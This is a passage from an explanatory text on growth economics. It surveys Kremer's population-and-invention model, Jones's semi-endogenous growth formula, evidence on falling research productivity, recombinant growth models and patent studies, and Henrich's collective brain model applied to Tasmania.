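In the chance models, a problem is more likely to be solved if more people work on it, so a larger population should make more discoveries. Economists reached a similar conclusion by asking how ideas differ from other goods.

### Ideas that everyone can use at once

A loaf of bread is a rival good because only one person can eat it, whereas a design is nonrival because any number of factories can use it at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of economic growth on this difference. In his example, a firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte disk drive. To double its output, the firm needs a second factory and a second workforce but not a second design. If it had also spent 20,000 hours on the design and produced a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would make three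 times the original storage.

Economists tie invention to population because everyone can use the same idea. The Stanford economist Charles Jones compares researchers to car workers. If a country doubles both its car workers and its population, it makes more cars but has no more cars per person. More researchers produce more ideas for everyone to use, so income per person depends on the total number of researchers.

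In Romer's model, growth depends on human capital, meaning people's education and training. He did not think population was the right measure, because a large population is not enough to produce growth. He also argued that a large home market in China or India was no substitute for trade with the rest of the world.

### A million years of population growth

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, tested the link between population and invention on data going back to one million BC. His simplest model has three assumptions. The first is that output depends on technology and on the number of people working a fixed amount of land, so each extra worker adds less than the last. The second, from Thomas Malthus, is that population rises until income per person falls back to a fixed level, so better technology eventually raises population rather than income per person. The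 third is that each person has the same chance of inventing something regardless of population size, so technology grows at the rate *gp*, where *p* is population and *g* is research productivity per person.

Together these give

growth rate of population = *gp* / (1 − α)

where α measures how much output rises with labour. If α is two thirds, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people. More people have more ideas, the ideas feed more people, and population growth accelerates. If technology had instead improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would have grown at a constant rate too.

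Kremer's figures show the acceleration:

| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |

Across 37 periods, each additional billion people was associated with annual population growth about half a percentage point faster, and population size alone accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. In 1960, three electrical engineers had fitted a similar curve and extended it, presumably in jest, to an infinite population on Friday 13 November 2026. World population on that date was a little over eight billion. Kremer attributed the slowdown in population growth since the 1960s to people having fewer children once they become rich enough.

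Even if Kremer's model fitted the data perfectly, it would not show whether inventions come from networks or from a few exceptional people. Kremer assumed only that a larger population contains proportionally more people "lucky or smart enough" to have new ideas, which is compatible with the view that one person in a million does all the inventing. The two views differ on whether inventions *per person* rise with population. The economist Simon Kuznets believed they do, because people in cities have more intellectual contact and can specialise. When Kremer let this effect vary, he found that total research output had to rise at least in proportion to population. This slightly favours Kuznets, because some of the extra researchers must have duplicated one another's work, and something must have offset that duplication. But Kremer advised treating these estimates cautiously.

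### Five regions in 1500

His other test used regions that had lost contact with one another. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several of them. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have progressed faster.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
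|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with the farming, cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya, followed by mainland Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians lacked several of the mainland's tools. On Flinders Island, near Tasmania, the last inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If size made no difference to technology, the chance of the four inhabited regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 24. With Flinders Island included, it would be 1 in 120.

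That calculation assumes that every order would be equally likely if population had no effect. But land area also affects many other things, and a larger landmass is likely to have more climates and more domesticable species. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, the Jared Diamond essay in *Discover* that Kremer relied on for Tasmania, emphasises isolation. For the Tasmanians, though, isolation and a small population had much the same effect, because both left them few people to learn from.

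Kremer also used the model, set to match the Old World, to predict population densities elsewhere. It predicted 0.034 people per square kilometre for Australia and 0.031 for Tasmania, both close to the estimates. For the Americas it predicted 0.056, less than a sixth of the estimated density. The estimate he used for the Americas was at the low end of those available, so the model's error may have been larger.

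### Doubts about the data and the cause

Most of Kremer's figures after 10,000 BC come from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 atlas of population history. They wrote that there were almost no data for Germany before the late Middle Ages, and they preferred their world total for AD 1 partly because it fitted a smooth exponential curve. As Kremer pointed out, such smoothing should hide an acceleration, so it probably didn't create his result. Still, he was partly testing the two historians' judgement. The archaeologists Hinz and Roe (2024), in *ESTER*, describe the global prehistoric population figures produced since the 1970s as educated guesses.

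Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He concluded that a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well as a steady acceleration over ten thousand years. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that a model with separate exponential periods needs more parameters to fit the data, and still fits badly after 1500, when the data are best. He accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 were too noisy to support either side. The acceleration of the past five centuries is therefore well established, but it supports Kremer's theory far less than a million years of acceleration would.

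The data for England are better. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) estimates productivity from wages and population. Wages rose when the Black Death and later plagues halved the population, and fell when the population recovered. By 1630 wages and population were both almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could not have happened if workers had become more productive in the meantime. The paper estimates zero productivity growth from 1250 to 1590, 2 percent per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5 percent per decade from 1810 to 1860. Kremer's model implies growth so slow before 1600 that it lies within the paper's margin of error.

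They suggest possible causes of the change around 1600, including the Reformation, the printing press, wider literacy and more international trade. Printing and trade let each person learn from more people, even if the population stays the same. Crafts and Mills (2009) tested directly whether population affected technological progress in pre-industrial England and found no evidence that it did. Kremer's theory doesn't require such an effect within one country, because the English could use ideas from elsewhere. He made the same point about Belgium, which had fewer people than Zaire but was richer because it was better able to use other countries' inventions.

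### The semi-endogenous formula

Kremer's simple equation also fails for the twentieth century. If technology grew in proportion to the number of people or researchers, growth should have accelerated enormously. But according to Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, American income per person grew by 1.75 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 1.95 percent from 1950 to 1994. He had already used evidence of this kind against Romer's model in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995), where he proposed a modified version. Economists usually write it as

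dA/dt = δ L^λ A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how much it rises per year, and L is the number of researchers. The constant δ sets the scale, and the theory depends mostly on the two exponents.

The exponent λ gives the effect of adding researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the new technology they produce in a year. If some of them duplicate one another's work, λ is less than 1. Merton's multiples are a reason to expect such duplication. In the Poisson model fitted to his doublets and triplets, doubling the number of people who try raises the share of findable discoveries that get made, from 57 to 82 percent. That is a 43 percent increase, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5. The calculation holds the supply of problems fixed, so λ would be higher if the extra researchers also opened up new ones.

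The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing knowledge affects the rate of new discovery. If φ is above zero, earlier discoveries make new ones easier, as the battery did for the telegraph. If it is below zero, new discoveries get harder because people have already made the easy ones. Romer's model has a φ of exactly 1, so a constant number of researchers can keep technology growing at a constant percentage rate forever. Jones saw no reason to expect exactly 1 and thought a lower value was more plausible.

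To find long-run growth, divide both sides by A:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ / A^(1−φ)

The growth rate can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n*. The bottom grows at (1 − φ) times the growth rate of technology. Setting them equal gives

long-run growth rate = λ*n* / (1 − φ)

This formula includes the growth rate of the number of researchers, but not the number itself. That number cannot grow faster than the population forever, so long-run growth ultimately depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. This is called semi-endogenous growth because technology comes from research within the economy, but its long-run pace is set by a rate from outside the model.

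Suppose that λ is 1, φ is one half, and the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year. Technology then grows by 2 percent a year. If the number of researchers doubles overnight and keeps growing by 1 percent a year, technology immediately starts growing by 4 percent. As technology rises above its old path, each further percentage gain takes more research. Growth slows to 2.7 percent after 69 years and eventually returns to 2 percent, but the higher level of technology is permanent. After 69 years technology is 2.25 times what it would otherwise have been, and in the long run it is four times as high, because the multiple approaches 2^(λ/(1−φ)). In Romer's model, the same doubling would have raised growth to 4 percent permanently.

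Jones (1998), in *Growth*, reviewed several idea-based theories and found that population size generally affects either the long-run growth rate or the long-run level of income. A larger population is therefore valuable even if it has no permanent effect on the growth rate.

### More researchers for the same growth

If φ is below 1, keeping growth steady takes more and more researchers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) by measuring research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They calculated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers.

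They wanted evidence on single products as well as the whole economy so they could test a rival theory. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, so researchers may be spread over more of them. Total research could then rise without any product getting more attention. In that case, research productivity should be constant for a single product.

Research productivity fell for computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip had doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a pattern called Moore's law. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of chip makers and their equipment suppliers and found that each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Because the growth rate was unchanged, research productivity had fallen to about an eighteenth of its former level.

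They found the same pattern in farming. Yields per acre of corn and soybeans rose fairly steadily, while research on better seeds for each crop grew about 23-fold between 1969 and 2009. Counting research on pests and weeds as well made the increase smaller, but research productivity still fell.

For medicine, they compared years of life saved with the number of scientific publications on a disease. In 1985, each published clinical trial on cancer was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was little more than one. The decline was not continuous, since research productivity for cancer had risen in the decade before 1985. The measure is rougher than those for chips and crops because survival depends on smoking, screening and access to care as well as on new treatments.

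Across the American economy, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s while productivity growth fell by almost half, so research productivity fell by a factor of about 41. According to an essay on the blog *Nintil*, a later study by Böing and Hünermund used the same approach outside the United States.

The figures for the whole economy imply that (1 − φ)/λ is about 3.1. If λ is 1, φ is about −2.1, which means that discoveries make later ones much harder. Kremer's calibration set φ to 0.4 and λ to 1.2, which gives a ratio of 0.5. The ratios differ mainly because Kremer compared technological growth with population, which grew at 1 percent a year, while Bloom and colleagues compared it with research effort, which grew by more than 4 percent a year as countries put a larger share of their people into research. The formula is about researchers, so the higher ratio is the better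 guide. It implies that doubling the number of researchers raises the long-run level of technology by 25 percent, whereas Kremer's ratio implies that it would quadruple.

At a ratio of 3.1, a population growing by 1 percent a year sustains technological growth of only about 0.3 percent a year. The faster growth of recent decades must then have come mostly from changes that cannot continue indefinitely, such as longer schooling and a rising share of workers in research. Jones reached a similar result by a separate calculation. According to the summary in *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, on the blog *For Our Posterity*, such temporary changes contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2 percent annual growth in the United States since the 1950s.

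### The burden of knowledge

One explanation for falling research productivity is that new researchers have more to learn. *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), by Benjamin Jones (not the Jones of the formula), develops this idea. As knowledge accumulates, people must either study longer before they can add to it, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialise more narrowly, which makes each person less able to invent without colleagues.

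He tested this on American patents from the last quarter of the twentieth century. Inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average number of inventors per patent grew by about a third, and inventors became less likely to switch fields. These trends fit his theory, though teams could also have grown because travel and communication became cheaper, or because laboratories named co-inventors more freely.

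The burden also makes connections between people more important. If each person can master only five ideas, going from twenty ideas to forty raises the number of people needed to try every pair from at least 19 to at least 78. There are more possible combinations, but each person can try a smaller share of them. This growth in possible combinations is the starting point of the recombinant growth models that economists developed later.

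### Disputes over research productivity

Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage improvement as constant output. In a *Should-Read* post for Equitable Growth, the economist Brad DeLong asked why that should be the benchmark. Doubling a chip from 2,000 transistors adds 2,000, but doubling it from 2 billion adds 2 billion. If output is the number of transistors added, 18 times as many researchers produce a million times as much, so each is far more productive than before.

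Both measures are correct. A falling percentage gain per researcher shows that φ is below 1, which is enough for the semi-endogenous model, but it doesn't show that φ is below zero. If φ is one half, each discovery still makes the next one easier, but not by enough for a fixed number of researchers to sustain exponential growth. "Harder to find" can therefore mislead when it refers only to the percentage measure.

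Others think that research is as productive as ever and that the problem arises after the research stage. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of all American firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research input rose, and the percentage increase in patents associated with a 1 percent increase in research was flat or rising. The link between a firm's patent growth and its growth in output per worker stayed fairly steady, which is evidence against the possibility that firms were patenting smaller ideas. The growth that firms achieved apart from their patents declined.

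That could include growth from ideas they picked up from other firms. Jerry Coughter, writing about the study for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, lists weaker knowledge spillovers, market concentration and fewer new businesses among the explanations researchers have proposed for slow productivity growth. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in *Asterisk*, attributes the slow growth to markets in which innovative firms now find it harder to commercialise their inventions and win customers.

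*The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a US Census Bureau working paper on manufacturing from 1976 to 2018, reports that research has raised firms' productivity by increasing amounts and that new ideas make rivals' technology obsolete faster. The faster obsolescence could reconcile the two sets of results, because if one firm's invention replaces another's, the inventor gains a great deal while the economy gains only the improvement over the old invention.

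These recent estimates measure how a firm's output or patents respond to its own research, not λ or φ for the whole economy. A firm that doubles its research can still draw on everything that other firms have discovered. The estimates are good evidence that researchers inside firms have not become less inventive, but the ratio of 3.1 still describes how much research the country has needed for its growth.

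### A shrinking population

Women in rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, too few to keep the population stable without immigration. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens to technology if the world's population declines indefinitely. In the standard models, living standards stop rising while the population gradually vanishes.

In the formula, fewer researchers contribute each year, so the yearly additions to technology shrink towards zero. If the number of researchers falls at a constant rate *d*, and technology now grows at rate *r*, the additions sum to a finite ceiling:

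final technology / present technology = [1 + (1 − φ)*r* / (λ*d*)]^(1/(1−φ))

Suppose technology grows by 2 percent a year and the number of researchers starts to fall by 1 percent a year. If λ is 1 and φ is 0.5, technology eventually reaches four times its present level. If φ is instead −2.1, it never quite doubles. If the number of researchers stayed constant, technology would grow without limit in both cases, although its growth rate would still fall towards zero.

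The number of researchers can rise for a long time while the population falls. In a review of semi-endogenous growth, Jones suggests that many more exceptionally talented people in China and India, and many more such women everywhere, could become researchers. He also considers machines replacing people in research, in which case the number of researchers would no longer depend on births.

Jones also found that if a society waits too long to adopt the best available policy, its population can still dwindle and its living standards stagnate. The economist Samuel Kortum (2022), discussing *The End of Economic Growth?* at the Hoover Institution, worried less about the loss of growth than about the planet emptying of people. Picturing the last million people on Earth, he was not sure he cared "if they're only 2.7 times richer than us".

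## Models and patent evidence of recombination, from 1998

The semi-endogenous formula relates growth to the number of researchers but does not describe how they arrive at ideas. The economist Martin Weitzman proposed a mechanism in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), comparing research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. In his model, people combine existing ideas and spend money finding out whether the result works. If it does, they have one more idea to combine with the rest.

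### More pairs than anyone can test

Clancy, in *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, illustrates the model with small numbers. Suppose people start with 100 ideas, 1 percent of all pairs turn out to be useful, and in each round people test every pair they have not yet tried. The 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs, which yield 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas make 11,026 pairs, of which 6,076 are untested. Continuing in this way, and rounding down, gives:

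| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

The stock of ideas takes two rounds to double at first, but in the sixth round it grows more than ninefold. Real economies don't grow like this, which Weitzman attributes to the cost of testing. If each test costs $1 million, the output of the United States in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests a year. That is enough for any of the first six rounds but not for the seventh. From then on people have more pairs than they can afford to test, so the number of pairs no longer limits growth.

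*Endogenous Recombinant Growth* (Tsur and Zemel, 2006) sets out the general version, in which the chance that a pair of ideas yields a useful new one rises with spending on that pair. As pairs multiply, spending per pair and each pair's chance of success shrink towards zero, but the cost of each useful idea settles at a constant. If a society spends a fixed share of its output on research, its knowledge and output then grow at a constant percentage rate. Tsur and Zemel also let the society choose that share, and found that a society with too little capital may never find research worth paying for, and so stagnate despite having plenty of ideas to combine.

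Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited much more by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones than by their ability to think of them. If he is right, a society that already has more ideas than it can test would gain little from a new source of untested ideas and much more from a cheaper way of testing them.

But growth in his model is steady only if the success rate stays constant. Clancy points out that if ideas become harder to combine, growth can stop, and if they become easier, it can become infinite. The model also implies that a constant population can keep growth steady by spending a constant share of output on research. American experience contradicts this, since productivity growth slowed despite a large rise in research effort.

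### The best of many combinations

Weitzman counted useful ideas. Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, instead assumed that an economy uses only the best idea for each job, since people who have light bulbs gain little from also having candles. He treated every combination as a recipe whose quality is a random draw, and most recipes are poor. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations weren't like chicken ice cream, after his colleague Paul Romer presented the enormous number of possible ones at a seminar.

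Jones used thin-tailed distributions, in which very good draws become rare very quickly. In the simplest one, the chance that a draw exceeds *x* is e^(−*x*), so about one draw in a thousand exceeds 6.9 and one in a million exceeds 13.8. Among *K* draws, the best is typically near the value that only one draw in *K* exceeds:

K e^(−x) = 1, so x = ln K

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling the best result from 6.9 to 13.8 takes a thousand times as many draws. If the number of draws grew by a constant percentage each year, the best result would rise by a fixed amount each year, and its percentage growth would fall toward zero.

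Combinations can supply draws much faster than that. If a recipe can include or omit each of *N* ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes. The logarithm of 2^N is 0.69*N*, so the best recipe improves in proportion to the number of ingredients. The last two columns of the table apply the same calculation to pairs alone.

| Ingredients | Recipes of any size | Best recipe | Pairs only | Best pair |
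|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6.9 | 45 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 1 million | 13.9 | 190 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 27.7 | 780 | 6.7 |
| 80 | 10^24 | 55.5 | 3,160 | 8.1 |

If recipes can be any size, increasing the number of ingredients by 2 percent a year makes the best recipe 2 percent better each year. If recipes can only be pairs, each doubling of the ingredients adds only about 1.4 to the best recipe's quality, and growth fades. Growth also fades under any other fixed limit on recipe size, so Jones's result requires that inventions can have more and more parts.

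The result also depends on how recipe quality is distributed. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best recipe improves at half the rate at which ingredients accumulate. If the logarithm of quality is normally distributed, growth accelerates. An earlier model by Samuel Kortum produced steady growth without combinations by assuming a distribution in which large improvements are more common, so steady growth is not evidence that inventions are recombinations.

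Jones tried to distinguish the two models using patents. In Kortum's model, each improvement is large, so a constant number of patents a year is enough for steady growth. In Jones's model, improvements are small, so steady growth requires a rising number of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fit Kortum's model. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received slightly more. The number of breakthrough patents, identified by their wording, rose more than 20-fold over the last century, although it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The evidence favours small improvements, although changes in patent law may explain part of the rise. It does not show that the improvements come from recombination, because other processes could also produce a growing number of small improvements.

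### Choosing what to test

With only 266 ingredients, there are about as many possible recipes as atoms in the observable universe, far too many for anyone to test. Jones replies that people can discard most bad ideas at a glance, as chess grandmasters ignore most of the available moves. He quotes the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who wrote that useless combinations never enter an inventor's mind.

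This reply conflicts with Weitzman's view. As Clancy explains, if evaluating every recipe took resources, the number of evaluations needed would grow faster than the resources available, and progress would slow. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, people become worse at sorting through combinations as the number of combinations grows. Progress slows in that model too, but never stops.

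The need to choose well also means that exceptional people could matter, since some may be much better than others at recognising a promising combination before testing it. Jones's model does not include such differences. It also treats each recipe as an independent draw, although recipes that share ingredients are probably similar, so one success can be a clue to the next.

### How one novelty opens others

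The biologist Stuart Kauffman used the phrase *adjacent possible* for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Each step makes new things possible, so what people can invent next depends on what they have already made.

The economist W. Brian Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak simulated this process in 2006 with logic circuits. Their program started with one simple component, a gate that outputs 0 only when both its inputs are 1. It wired randomly chosen circuits together and checked the results against a list of useful functions. When a circuit performed one of these functions better or with fewer parts than before, the program kept it as a component for later circuits.

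After about 250,000 steps, the program had built a circuit that adds two eight-digit binary numbers. Such a circuit has 16 inputs and nine outputs, and there are about 10^177,554 functions of that size, so a blind search would have had practically no chance of finding it. The program succeeded because simpler circuits were useful in themselves and became parts of the adder. When Arthur and Polak took the simpler functions off the list, complex circuits no longer appeared. The simulation shows that recombination can produce a complicated device without a clever inventor, provided that there are useful intermediate steps and easy testing, both of which Arthur and Polak supplied.

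In 2014 Francesca Tria and colleagues modelled the adjacent possible with an urn of coloured balls, in which each colour stands for a word, a song or an idea. Someone draws a ball at random and returns it with ρ extra copies, so colours that have been drawn become more common. If the colour had never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in colours not yet in the urn. When ν is smaller than ρ, the number of different colours drawn grows roughly as the number of draws raised to the power ν/ρ. If ν is half of ρ, a hundred times as many draws produce about ten times as many different colours.

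Tria and colleagues found slowing growth of this kind in the words of books, edits to Wikipedia, tags on a bookmarking site and songs people played online. Related novelties also clustered more than they did when the researchers shuffled the order of events. But a song that is new to a listener already exists, so much of this evidence is about how people explore existing things, and evidence about invention has to come from records of inventions.

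### Two centuries of patent codes

Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014), in *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, studied US patents from 1790 to 2010. Patent examiners give each patent one or more codes for the technologies that make it new. There are about 161,000 codes in 474 classes. One code, for example, covers measuring and testing with superconductors that work above 30 kelvin. Youn and colleagues counted the first use of a code as a new technology and the first use of a particular set of codes as a new combination.

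Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations grew together. New codes then became much rarer, while new combinations kept pace with patents. Over the whole period, about 60 percent of patents introduced a new combination and 40 percent reused an old one. The share of patents with only one code fell from nearly half in the nineteenth century to about 12 percent. Youn and colleagues concluded that invention comes almost entirely from combining existing technologies.

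The codes may exaggerate how rare new technologies are. Whenever the patent office creates a code, it also applies the code to older patents. This keeps the records consistent but dates each technology to the earliest patent in which examiners later recognised it. A recent technology that doesn't yet have its own code will look like a combination of old ones.

The 60 percent figure is also hard to interpret. The codes make about 13 billion possible pairs, so if examiners assigned several codes to each patent at random, almost every combination would be new. The 40 percent of patents that reuse a combination are more informative, because they show that inventors repeat combinations far more often than a random search would.

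Most new combinations also draw on the same field or related ones. In the decades after the Second World War, about 30 percent of patents with several codes had all of them in one class, and by 2010 about half did. Even the patent on recombinant DNA, a technique for joining genetic material from different organisms, had 20 of its 24 codes in the same class.

Other studies find that the rate of new combinations has not been constant. Jones cites a study by Ufuk Akcigit, William Kerr and Tom Nicholas in which the share of patents with a new combination rose from 50 percent in the 1800s to more than 75 percent in recent decades. *Inventing modern invention*, by Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues, reports a surge in new combinations between 1920 and 1950. All three studies find that new combinations are common, but their different trends suggest that the rate depends partly on how researchers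 define a new combination.

### Unfamiliar combinations

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant uncertainty in technological search*, measured the usefulness of inventions by later citations of their patents. Inventors who experimented with unfamiliar components and combinations produced less useful inventions on average, but their results varied more.

Unfamiliar combinations can be worse on average but produce more breakthroughs if their value varies more. Suppose the value of familiar combinations follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while unfamiliar ones have a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About one familiar combination in 740 will exceed a value of 3, compared with one unfamiliar combination in 100. A society that keeps its best inventions and forgets its failures would gain from the unfamiliar ones, though an inventor with time for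 only a few attempts might sensibly avoid them.

The most highly cited scientific papers seem to draw mainly on conventional combinations of earlier work. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi and colleagues examined 17.9 million papers. For each pair of journals that a paper cited, they compared how often the two were cited together with how often this would happen by chance. Papers that relied mostly on conventional pairs but included a few unusual ones were about twice as likely as the average paper to be highly cited.

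Mukherjee, Uzzi and colleagues (2015) later found that unusual pairings had become rarer, even though the number of possible pairings kept growing. The burden of knowledge could explain this, since each researcher knows a shrinking share of what there is to combine. But pairs of journals are only a rough guide to how someone had an idea, because authors also add references after the work is finished. A mostly conventional paper could also be highly cited because other scientists find it easier to understand and use.

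### What would count against recombination

"New technologies are never created from nothing," Arthur and Polak wrote, in a passage that Youn and colleagues quote. This is hard to dispute because recombination in so loose a sense includes every invention. A drug, for example, combines groups of atoms, and each group is a combination of atoms.

Researchers can avoid this by defining the elements before they look at the inventions. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) did this for patented anti-allergic drugs, using functional groups as the elements. These are the standard clusters of atoms that chemists use to explain how a molecule behaves. Of the new drugs from 1990 to 2010, 79 percent combined known groups in a new way and 13 percent contained a group found in no earlier drug in the data.

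These figures could have come out differently, so they are evidence for recombination. Teng also found that 44 percent of the drugs were new combinations that included a group pioneered by another firm and new to the drug's maker. This finding bears most directly on the population view, because it shows firms building on parts that others had introduced. However, chemists often look for drugs by varying known structures, so recombination is probably more common in drug development than in many other fields.

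Some discoveries do add a new element. In 1895 the physicist Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays when he noticed a fluorescent screen glowing near an electrical discharge tube, even though he had covered the tube with black card. In 1831 Michael Faraday wound two coils of wire around an iron ring and saw a brief current in one coil whenever he switched the current in the other on or off. This was electromagnetic induction, the principle behind the electric generator.

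Both men combined familiar equipment, but neither X-rays nor induced currents were among the ideas they had combined. Neither man could have worked out his discovery by listing the parts of his apparatus. Muthukrishna and Henrich can accommodate X-rays because they count lucky accidents as a separate source of innovation. Induction fits that category less well, since Faraday was looking for a way to produce electricity from magnetism.

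New elements can be rare and still account for much of progress. In Jones's model, adding an eleventh ingredient doubles the number of possible recipes, from 1,024 to 2,048. In Teng's data, among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new functional group prompted a larger rise in the firm's share price and received more citations than recombinations did. The proportion of inventions that are recombinations therefore doesn't measure recombination's share of progress.

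There is also evidence against the more specific claim that breakthroughs come from joining distant ideas. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Recombination in Breakthrough Innovation*, Kaplan and Vakili studied patents in carbon nanotechnology. They identified patents that started new topics by using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together, rather than the patent office's codes. These patents came more often from narrow searches within a field than from broad recombination, perhaps because someone who knows a field well is more likely to notice an anomaly. Broad recombination was associated with economic value, as was novelty itself. Connections between fields may therefore be more useful for making money from new ideas than for coming up with them.

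## The collective brain theory and its tests, from 2004

Without writing, a skill survives only if someone learns it from a person who has it, and learners make mistakes. Skills can therefore be lost, though models of recombination usually assume that people keep the ideas they already have. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this learning process to explain how an isolated society could lose useful skills. The collective brain theory grew out of that model.

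### Copying the most skilled person

The model follows one skill, such as making fishing nets, among *N* people who can learn from one another. Everyone in each generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous one, and most do worse. The most common result falls short of that person's skill by an amount α, which is large for skills that are hard to learn. Results also vary by an amount β, so a few lucky or inventive learners surpass the person they copied.

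Henrich assumed that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of unusually good results. Its average lies 0.577β above its most common value, and the best of *N* people typically stands β(0.577 + ln *N*) above that value. If the older generation's most common skill level is *m*, then

old average = m + 0.577β

best person = m + β(0.577 + ln N)

new average = best person − α + 0.577β

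Subtracting the old average from the new one gives

change in average skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Copying losses pull the average down, while a larger population pulls it up because it contains a better person to copy. The two effects balance when

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose α is seven times β. The critical population size is then e^(7 − 0.577), or about 616. A larger population will improve the skill, and a smaller one will gradually lose it. Only about one learner in 1,100 matches or beats the person they copied, so a generation of 616 has a 43 percent chance of producing at least one. When such a learner appears, they are typically far enough ahead to make up for the generations that produced none.

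| Difficulty of the skill (α/β) | People needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Each step in the table multiplies the population needed by 2.7, so doubling the population adds only 0.69 to the α/β it can sustain. For the same reason, the best of many random recipes improves with the logarithm of the number of draws.

Henrich's 2004 model relies on exceptional people, although he later argued against the heroic view of invention. In the case with 616 people, the most skilled person is about five standard deviations above average, compared with about three in a normal distribution. The model has no inborn differences in talent, so these people are exceptional because of how their learning turned out, but a large population still helps only because its best member is more skilled. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) objects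 that the model works only if people can reach implausibly high levels of skill. Krist Vaesen had tried a normal distribution in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012) and found that shrinking populations still lost skills, though the risk was somewhat lower.

### Tasmania

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, one of the isolated regions in Kremer's comparison. People had lived there for more than 20,000 years when the sea cut them off from Australia. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

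The archaeological record suggests that some of this difference came from loss. At the Rocky Cape site, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by 3 to 1 about 7,000 years ago and by 15 to 1 about 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago.

About 4,000 people lived in Tasmania at European contact. Henrich left out children and assumed that men and women learned different skills, which gave an *N* of about 1,000, or 800 without older people unlikely to learn new skills. By his formula, a population of that size can keep only skills with an α/β below about 7.4. If the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill with an α/β of 8 goes from improving by 0.87β per generation to declining by 0.52β. A skill with an α/β of 7 still improves, but at about a quarter of its former rate. The model can therefore explain why the Tasmanians' stone tools became finer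 while their bone tools disappeared.

Other archaeologists had suggested that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich replied by comparing the Tasmanians with the peoples of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, who lived in a similar but colder place and also hunted seals and birds. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with larger groups to the north. The comparison counts against the climate explanation, but it can't separate the effect of having more people to copy from the effect of having neighbours who had already invented these things.

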